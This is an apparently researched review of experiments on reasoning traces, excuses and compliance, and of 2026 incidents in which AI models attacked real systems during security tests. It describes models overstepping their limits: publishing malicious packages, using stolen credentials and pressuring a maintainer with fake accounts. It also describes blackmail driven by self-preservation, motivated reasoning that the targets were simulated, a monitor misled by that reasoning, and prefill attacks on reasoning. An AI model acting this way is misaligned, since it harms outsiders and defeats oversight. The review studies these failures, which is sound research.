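Changing the whole reasoning trace often changes whether a model complies, and in some models changing the first sentence is enough. There is much less evidence about the effect of changing a single excuse. The closest experiment looked at self-preservation as a stated motive for blackmail and found almost no effect. None of the studies below removed a fictional excuse from a trace and measured how often the model then refused.

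### One request, several traces

If a model settles on refusal before it starts reasoning, the trace it writes shouldn't affect whether it complies. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by giving four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five traces and then five answers from each trace, for up to 25 answers in total. A judge model that saw only the request and the answer scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help).

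The table shows the average standard deviation of scores across all answers to a request and across answers that share a trace.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

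Fixing the trace roughly halved the variation in the two DeepSeek models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of this drop would occur even if traces had no effect, because a rare outcome is less likely to appear in five answers than in 25. If a model complied 10% of the time regardless of its trace, the average standard deviation would be about 0.28 across 25 answers and 0.17 across five. Qwen3-8B's variation fell by the same proportion, so its figures alone are weak evidence that traces affect compliance.

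The evidence from individual requests is more convincing. The distilled Llama model wrote five traces for one request about identity theft, and the researchers sampled ten answers from each trace. Three traces led to refusal in all ten answers and the other two led to full compliance in all ten, a split that chance can't plausibly explain.

A complete trace can include the decision itself, though. For example, one of GPT-OSS-20B's printed traces ends with the sentence that the model must refuse. A trace also doesn't always determine the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) gave a distilled Llama model compliant traces for 100 requests that it normally refused, and it complied with 48% of them.

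### The opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the distilled Llama model's reasoning trace often determines the outcome. This finding comes from 32 requests, which they chose because the trace clearly changed the outcome. To test the first sentence directly, they took openings from the model's traces and ran 15 completions from each.

Openings with almost the same meaning led to opposite results. On the identity theft request, the average score was 0.98 when the model began by trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher.

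None of the printed openings contains an excuse, so a sentence can determine the outcome without justifying anything. Nine mention that a user or someone else is asking for the material, and all nine had average scores of 0.07 or lower in the Llama model. If mentioning the user helped the model displace responsibility, we would expect higher scores. Openings in which the model treated the task as its own problem mostly led to compliance. Perhaps mentioning a user makes the text more like an assistant handling a request, which often ends in refusal in the training data. But these examples cover only six requests.

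### Changes of mind that change nothing

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* also finds that the outcome settles early, in a broader set of harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers had four open models write eight traces per prompt, cut each trace at several points and sampled eight answers from every cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that refuse. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace, where a split of 95% to 5% would give 0.19.

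The researchers also looked at points where a trace seems to change direction. Three frontier models labelled each sentence in traces for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Wherever the leaning switched, the researchers sampled 100 answers from just before the switch and 100 from just after it. In about 74% of cases, at least 95% of the answers from before the switch already agreed.

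A fictional excuse that follows a sentence of hesitation is a switch of this kind. If it behaves like the others, it usually comes too late to change whether the model complies. But the first fifth of a trace can be long enough to contain an excuse. The harmful traces in *HarmThoughts* averaged 56 sentences, so a fifth of an average trace is about 11 sentences.

The choice of prompts explains part of the difference from Yamaguchi and colleagues' results. Many prompts have an obvious answer, so reasoning has little effect on the outcome. In this study, between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome whether reasoning was on or off. The 32 requests in the sentence-by-sentence test were at the opposite extreme, with no obvious answer.

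### Excuses that experimenters supply

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing appeals to fiction in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They combined 200 harmful requests with ten handwritten justifications, six citing fiction and four citing exams or teaching. They tested 11 open models from three families.

In one version, the user made the harmful request and gave the justification. In the other, the user asked a harmless question, such as a math problem, but the model's trace began with the harmful request and almost the same justification, worded as the model's own thought.

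When the text was in the reasoning trace, the smallest model in each family gave the fewest harmful answers. Larger distilled DeepSeek models tended to be more vulnerable to the text in the trace but more resistant to it when it came from the user. A model can therefore resist a justification from a user and still follow it when it appears as the model's own thought.

Yang, Lee and colleagues averaged their results over all ten justifications. They don't report the fictional ones separately, so we can't tell whether an appeal to fiction worked better than an appeal to an exam.

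It is also unclear how much the justifications contributed to compliance. A model may simply continue with the harmful request because it is already in the trace. In a related test, the researchers started traces with irrelevant but harmless thoughts. They read 30 cases in which the largest DeepSeek model failed to recover, and in 28 of them it had continued the irrelevant line of thought.

Each justification also ended by stating that the model must answer, and this order could have had more effect than the appeal to fiction before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model solving arithmetic problems tended to follow the answer text in its reasoning, even when it had written that reasoning itself. A useful control would keep the harmful request and the order but leave out the justification.

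Inserted text can also push a model towards refusal. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, monitored the traces of six open models that handle images and text. When a step looked unsafe, they rejected it and inserted a short reminder to think safely. Doing this within the first three steps was usually enough. On one benchmark, the success rate of attacks on LlamaV-o1 fell from 63.3% to 5.7%.

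Phrases that only told the model to think again had little effect, so the reference to safety seems to have mattered. But the reminder that Qin and colleagues tried against role-play did not help, so reminders don't work against every frame.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports that the same text steered refusals more strongly when inserted at the start of the reasoning than in the middle or at the end.

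### Stated motives for blackmail

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons that models themselves write, using a blackmail scenario adapted from an earlier test. A model acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threaten to expose the affair, often after writing that they must survive.

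For each of four open models, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and reran the model 100 times from each sentence. Models often repeat a deleted idea later in the trace, so the researchers kept resampling until it no longer reappeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, sooner than any other kind of sentence.

The researchers sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They then compared the outcomes with and without each idea using Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of an outcome type in the two conditions, the divergence is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the six types, and it is 0 when the probabilities are the same in both conditions.

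Removing statements about self-preservation gave a divergence of only about 0.001–0.003. With only two possible outcomes, a rise in the chance of blackmail from 50% to 53% would give a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Adding statements about self-preservation also made almost no difference, whether the researchers or the model wrote them.

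Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. After the sentence is removed, the model can still read the emails announcing the wipe and the prompt's instruction to consider what its situation means for its goals, so it could act on the motive without stating it. Likewise, deleting a remark about fiction from the pupil's trace would leave Tom in the prompt.

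In another test, the researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting doubts, ethical concerns and similar remarks into the model's reasoning. Sentences that they wrote themselves or took from other traces had effects close to zero on average. Sentences that the model generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. A study that inserts handwritten excuses could therefore underestimate the effect of excuses the model generates itself.

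A sentence can also predict the outcome almost perfectly while having little effect on it. When Qwen3-8B assessed job applications, it rejected the candidate 99% of the time after writing that the answer was therefore no. That sentence had a tiny effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. An excuse could likewise appear in most compliant traces without affecting whether the model complies.

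A prompt can influence a trace without producing any one decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint attributed to a professor made a distilled Qwen model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, along with longer and longer opening portions of that trace. The wrong answer usually became more common gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. A story in the prompt could likewise shift many small choices in a trace that never mentions fiction.

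### Pressure that becomes part of the argument

Moral questions also test whether reasoning protects a model from bad reasons. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 2,000 moral questions and 1,000 factual ones, each with two possible answers. A note before the question claimed, without argument, that experts or a majority favoured one answer. They collected 972,000 responses to questions with such notes.

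On moral questions, strongly worded misleading notes made models abandon a correct answer 37.1% of the time. Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning first raised the rate to 50.7%. Much of the increase came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which went from 11.5% to 90.7%. Without it, the average rises only from 40.4% to 45.7%. Three of the nine models abandoned correct answers less often when they reasoned, but GPT-4o's rate rose from 13.1% to 34.1%.

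GPT-4o-mini then sorted 500 traces in which a model had given up a correct answer, half of them on moral questions. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the pressure had entered the reasoning, with similar rates for notes about experts (82.4%) and about a majority (80.8%). In another 16.0% of the moral cases, the model reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then gave the other one. This happened more often on factual questions (34.8%).

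These traces resemble excuses because the model uses an unsupported claim to help justify its answer. But this isn't displacement of responsibility, because the experts in the notes only vouch for the answer and don't accept blame for it. The models also weren't giving harmful help.

Kim and Flanigan sorted the traces but didn't edit them, so the 81.6% doesn't show that the reasoning caused the switch. A model could have accepted the note first and then argued for it. Reasoning of one or two sentences also leaves little room to reach a correct conclusion and then abandon it. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, about the same as guessing, so many of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses that were easy to give up.

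### Following an excuse and depending on one

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Replacing a whole trace can reverse the outcome because the trace includes the model's first description of the task, its plans and often its decision. Deleting one excuse leaves the other sentences in place, and they may already lead to the same answer.

Inserting an excuse into a model's reasoning can also make the model comply even if it rarely depends on excuses it writes itself. It might seldom write them, or write them only after it has begun to comply.

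Planted text seems to have a strong effect in Yang, Lee and colleagues' experiment and a weak one in Macar and colleagues', but the two groups planted very different text. Yang, Lee and colleagues opened the trace with a harmful request, a justification and an order to answer. Macar and colleagues added short remarks to reasoning already under way, mostly to discourage the model.

A model's own fictional excuse probably has little effect on whether it complies in most traces, and a larger effect when the excuse comes early and the model could still either comply or refuse. The self-preservation result makes a large average effect less likely, but it concerns a motive for blackmail, which differs from an excuse for complying. Yong and Bach found that excuses changed the model's internal signals of compliance and harm, so they may have some effect on refusal.

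### Removing a spontaneous fictional excuse

To isolate a spontaneous excuse, experimenters should use requests that don't mention fiction, such as the pupil's plain request for a forged note. They should choose requests that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, because otherwise there is no outcome to change. The experiment could then combine resampling with Macar and colleagues' way of keeping an idea out of the trace:

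1. Find traces in which the model supposes that the request is for a story or a play, and resample each one several hundred times from just before that sentence.
2. Compare how often the model supplies a usable note when the next sentence gives a fictional excuse, a different excuse or none. Whoever sorts the continuations should not see the outcome.
3. Run the model again from the same points, replacing every fictional excuse as soon as it appears with another sentence that the model generates there.
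4. Do the same for excuses of every kind.

Experimenters would need about 290 continuations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 80% to 70%.

In steps 3 and 4, they should replace the sentence containing the excuse and keep the rest of the trace. If they discarded every trace with an excuse, the remaining traces would include too many refusals, because a model is less likely to produce an excuse when it refuses.

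If compliance falls when the experimenters block only fictional excuses, those excuses have an effect that the model's other excuses don't replace. If it falls only when they block every kind of excuse, compliance depends on the model having some excuse, and a fictional one is one of several that work. If it doesn't fall in either case, the written excuse is probably a by-product that doesn't affect whether the model complies.

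The experimenters could then repeat the test with Tom's story in the prompt, where the written excuse might matter less.

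## What did the claim "it is only a simulation" do in the incidents of 2026?

In several security tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems while treating them in their reasoning as part of the exercise, and in the worst case as simulated. In that case, the claim seems to have had little effect on what the model did. When researchers added signs that a target was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real far more often but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its plan only when they stated outright that the target was real. In another model, inserting the claim or its opposite into the reasoning determined the outcome.

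"It is only a simulation" and "it is only a story" both present an act as doing no real harm. But a model that calls a real company simulated is factually wrong, while with the story, the pupil and the model both know that Tom is invented.

### What the models did

Each of Anthropic's incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. None of the prompts specified which systems the exercise covered, and the tests ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

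Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic deployed in June 2026, published a harmful software package in a public registry so that its practice target would install it. The registry removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database. After its practice target shut down, an internal research model searched for the target online and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.

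Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model tried eight times to abandon the task, but the exit command didn't work. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, though in most of that reasoning it treated the outside systems as part of the exercise.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a separate incident in July during tests with internet access deliberately left on. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 tried to get a harmful change accepted into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. In its trace, it called the people it targeted "personas". No real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

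### Anthropic changes its reading

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic took the traces largely at face value. It wrote that the models had acted on a false belief, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend).

According to the July post, Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was staged, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities behind the websites' security certificates and partly because the calendar showed 2026.

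A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness (a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task) as two alignment failures. The company also blamed the set-up, since a model that has been told it has no internet access has some reason to doubt that a real-looking website is real.

Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It conceded that Claude's own statements were not enough to support such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thought that Claude's reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated. As in July, the investigation found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence.

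### The same evidence, read twice

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real after only three of its actions, about 1% of the total. It described the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question 27% of the time.

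The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The fresh copies answered a direct question, while the model in the run had to raise the question itself. They also hadn't read the prompt saying there was no internet access, and someone who has read it should need more evidence before calling a website real. But that can't easily explain a difference this large, especially as the evidence kept accumulating for more than a thousand actions.

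Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to publish the package, the model usually said that they might, but by the time it published, it almost never said so. The decline is hard to explain by what the model had learned in between. After the model condensed its earlier work into one of its summaries, the share of answers acknowledging possible real effects rose again to about 40%. The answers seem to have depended on the length and content of the conversation as well as the evidence.

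The model's other answers also changed with factors that should have been irrelevant. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when told that its answer would stay private. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it would take that risk, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

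### What stopped them

In more direct tests, Anthropic resampled from important moments in the incidents after changing the evidence, the instructions or the reasoning.

| Model | Change before the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None, or extra signs that the system was real | Went ahead about 45% of the time either way |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the target was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route |
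| Internal research model | None | Stood down in 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model | Neutral text prefilled in its reasoning | Stood down in 14% |
| Internal research model | Prefill stating that the situation was real | Stood down in 100% |
| Internal research model | Prefill stating that it was simulated | Stood down in 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against it in 67% |
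| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A firmer note in the user's turn prohibiting access | Acted against it in 0% |

The Mythos 5 figures in the first row come from when the model was about to commit to its plan. At that point, the extra signs raised the share of traces in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. If the model had been attacking because it was confident it was in a simulation, this much doubt should have made the attack less likely.

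One possible reply is that a model can think "this might be real" and still believe that it probably isn't. The outright statement that the target was real ruled this out, and the model dropped the original plan. The model's beliefs about its situation therefore did affect what it did, but any possibility that the target was simulated was apparently enough for it to continue, however weak the evidence had become. The statement may also have worked partly as a rule, because saying that the target was not a copy built for the exercise implied that it was off limits. Even then, in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

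The results from the internal research model are the best evidence that a written claim can decide the outcome. But Anthropic changed what this model wrote, whereas it changed what Mythos 5 saw, so comparing the results doesn't show that one model depended on its claim and the other didn't. A model may also follow a planted claim without depending on the claims it writes itself. The neutral prefill raised the rate of standing down from 5.5% to 14%, which suggests that an interruption alone had a small effect.

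This model had also investigated the question much more seriously, spending roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was inside a replica. Over those tokens, the model labelled 31% of the evidence as real in its trace, while a fresh copy judging the same pieces separately labelled 66% as real. In the original run, the model stopped after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic counted that stop as a hopeful sign. However, the 5.5% in the table comes from reruns of that moment, so the stop may have been mostly luck.

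The model may have kept going because it hadn't been told it could stop. Anthropic added instructions saying that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. With these instructions, it always quit within four turns in reruns that started from the point where it lost its practice target. Without them, it didn't give up even with unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It left the real systems alone but always started looking for simulated targets elsewhere.

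Opus 4.7 used a different excuse. In its trace, it described the company as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach it from the exercise network and the names matched. More evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, but evidence about permission made a large one. The model said it had authorisation 75% of the time when asked, but when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had none. This is closer to fictional licence than the simulation claim is, because the model correctly identified the company as real but was wrong about what it was allowed to do.

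### Momentum

A model's own recent actions can also make it less likely to follow an instruction it would otherwise obey. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the next harmful step.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
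| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The more the model had written and done in pursuit of the plan, the more likely it was to continue. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The reminder gave no new evidence about whether the internet was real, so a change of belief is unlikely to explain the drop.

Momentum could also explain some of the biased reading of evidence. After a long record of attacks, it is easier for a model to continue by remarking on how realistic the simulation is than by admitting serious harm. On this account, the claim is partly a result of the behaviour, much like an excuse a model writes after it has started to comply.

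### Signs of doubt inside the model

Anthropic also looked for doubt that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a short text description. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its trace, 44 (19%) came with a description indicating that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. It found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

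This evidence is weak because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and the difference in the second measure is small. Anthropic also found descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" in 103 of 2,430 answers where the model called its actions harmless. But the model does argue in those answers that the environment is simulated, so the descriptions may only summarise the text. The results fit either a model with unstated doubts or one that believed its own argument. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

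### The misled monitor

The claim did have a clear effect on the language model that Anthropic uses to monitor transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When Anthropic ran this monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claim in the reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

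Howe and Carroll had found the same problem in a small monitor, and the Mythos 5 case shows that it also occurs in a much stronger monitor during a real incident. Removing the reasoning would not help in every case, because OpenAI's monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the internal model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it caused. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, then investigating any disagreements, would cover both cases but would take more compute.

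Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which check for attempts to leave a test environment, reliably detected this behaviour, and its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents.

### Sixteen clarifications

In August, the institute's researchers were also still unsure when the model in the British incident had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

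Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, addressed this by editing the model's notes. During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful change. They first replaced wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the attack would have real consequences. Another program invented realistic results for each of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

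The researchers ran 25 attempts at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when allowed to continue, it did so in every run, even with all 16. Preparing, attempting or completing an attack all counted as continuing.

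The edited summary said that the maintainer was outside the exercise, but it still listed further steps against the maintainer's project under the heading for what to do next. A model that gives more weight to its plan than to its background notes would keep going, which would again be momentum. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, the number of runs that continued fell to 3 of 25. That is still alarming, but the instruction stopped most of the attacks that had continued despite 16 clarifications.

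### Bad arguments for one conclusion

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer was not. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file.

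Opposite facts could also lead to the same conclusion. Mythos 5 sometimes took agreement between independent sources as a sign of a well-made simulation, although a real internet would produce the same agreement. Some arguments were circular. The model reasoned that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an uninvolved person, so the target must be part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues see the one-sidedness as evidence of motivated reasoning. Some of it would occur even without motivated reasoning, because the maintainer was real and there are few good arguments for a false conclusion. A fairer test would also include a simulated maintainer, to check whether the model made bad arguments that the person was real.

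Two other results are harder to explain away. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation. It also called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on, even with all 16 clarifications in its notes. In 18 of the 25 runs, another model judged that what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime was evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence for a link in only one run.

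### Saying one thing and doing another

Six of the seven models in the main comparison (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often continued the attack under conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight at most in the other three. The answers and the actions also come from different runs, and a direct question makes a model consider the maintainer, which it might not do while trying to solve the task. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm, so many of the attacks needed no claim that the harm was unreal.

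In a larger test with 100 invented security exercises, the models differed greatly in how often they tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
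| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

All of these runs took place in simulations, and GPT-6 Astra correctly said the results of its actions were fabricated in 89% of its runs. This makes its 32% rate hard to compare with the other rates. Every other model described the online services as real more often than as simulated. When models attacked, they also relied on claims about permission, for instance treating a routine message to continue as authorisation.

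### Better behaviour, or better guesses about the test?

Anthropic's newer models also did better in its own tests. In a simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. Since the situation was fake, the tests can't show whether the models would make the same claim about a real target or act on it.

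Anthropic mainly credits training. It had removed some exercises that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting that a task was impossible, and it now considers the removal a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues are less sure that training explains the improvement. In their larger test, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the cause of the improvement as the main disagreement between the two investigations.

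A review by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, might help to settle it. METR signed an agreement with Anthropic for an investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. When Järviniemi and colleagues published their findings on 23 October, UK AISI was also giving METR access to its transcripts, and METR's review was still to come.

### When "it is a test" went with less harm

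An older experiment found the opposite pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) used a blackmail scenario much like the one Macar and colleagues later studied. In one version, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

| What the model stated | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
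| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

The model did not blackmail more when it said that it was in an evaluation, so "this isn't real" does not always work as an excuse. An evaluation and a security exercise give a model different reasons for acting. In a security exercise, attacking the practice machines is the assigned task, so calling a target simulated makes the attack legitimate. In the blackmail scenario, nobody asked for blackmail, and a model that suspects an evaluation may expect the examiners to be judging its conduct.

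The comparison doesn't show that the statement changed the behaviour. Anthropic didn't assign the statements at random, so the runs in which the model said "real" may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic cautions that stated reasoning may not be faithful. An experiment like the one on the internal research model, with "this is a test" or "this is real" prefilled in otherwise identical runs, would be more informative. The result is still a reason not to treat all remarks about unreality as one excuse, because "this is a practice target" and "someone is testing me" can push a model in opposite directions.

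### A wrong fact and a stretched norm

The simulation excuse assumes that the target is simulated and that attacking simulated targets is acceptable. Both assumptions are correct on a practice machine. In the Mythos 5 incidents, the first was false, and the model itself had written that the attack would be wrong if the target were real.

The dispute in the pupil's case is whether putting a forged note in a story makes it acceptable to supply a note that someone can use. Nobody has a false belief about Tom. A certificate or business record could correct a mistake about a company, but it could not show how far the licence for fiction extends. The incidents are therefore not direct evidence that models have learned fictional licence or rely on it.

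The way the models handled reasons is more relevant. In the circular argument about the exercise, Mythos 5 kept the norm against attacking strangers and changed its view of the facts to fit, whereas a model that writes Tom's note keeps the facts and may stretch the norm. In each case, the model may be changing whichever is easier to change so that it can continue the task. The resampling results are also a reason for caution in studies of fiction, since a model can express much more doubt about its excuse without changing what it does.

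The closest thing to fictional licence appeared in training, where Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website was only a mock-up. In one case it used a colleague's payment card without clear authorisation, noting that it was in a sandbox anyway. About 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes contained behaviour of this kind. In the types of task where the behaviour was concentrated, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training, which is evidence against the idea that rewards steadily strengthened the excuse. Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulated settings may still have biased its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

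A rule against making that assumption might help, depending on its wording. Under OpenAI's current Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, models should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise. In the July incidents, Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation, so that exception could have applied. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state which targets and actions are in scope. It also asks them to tell a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it can't, and this instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.
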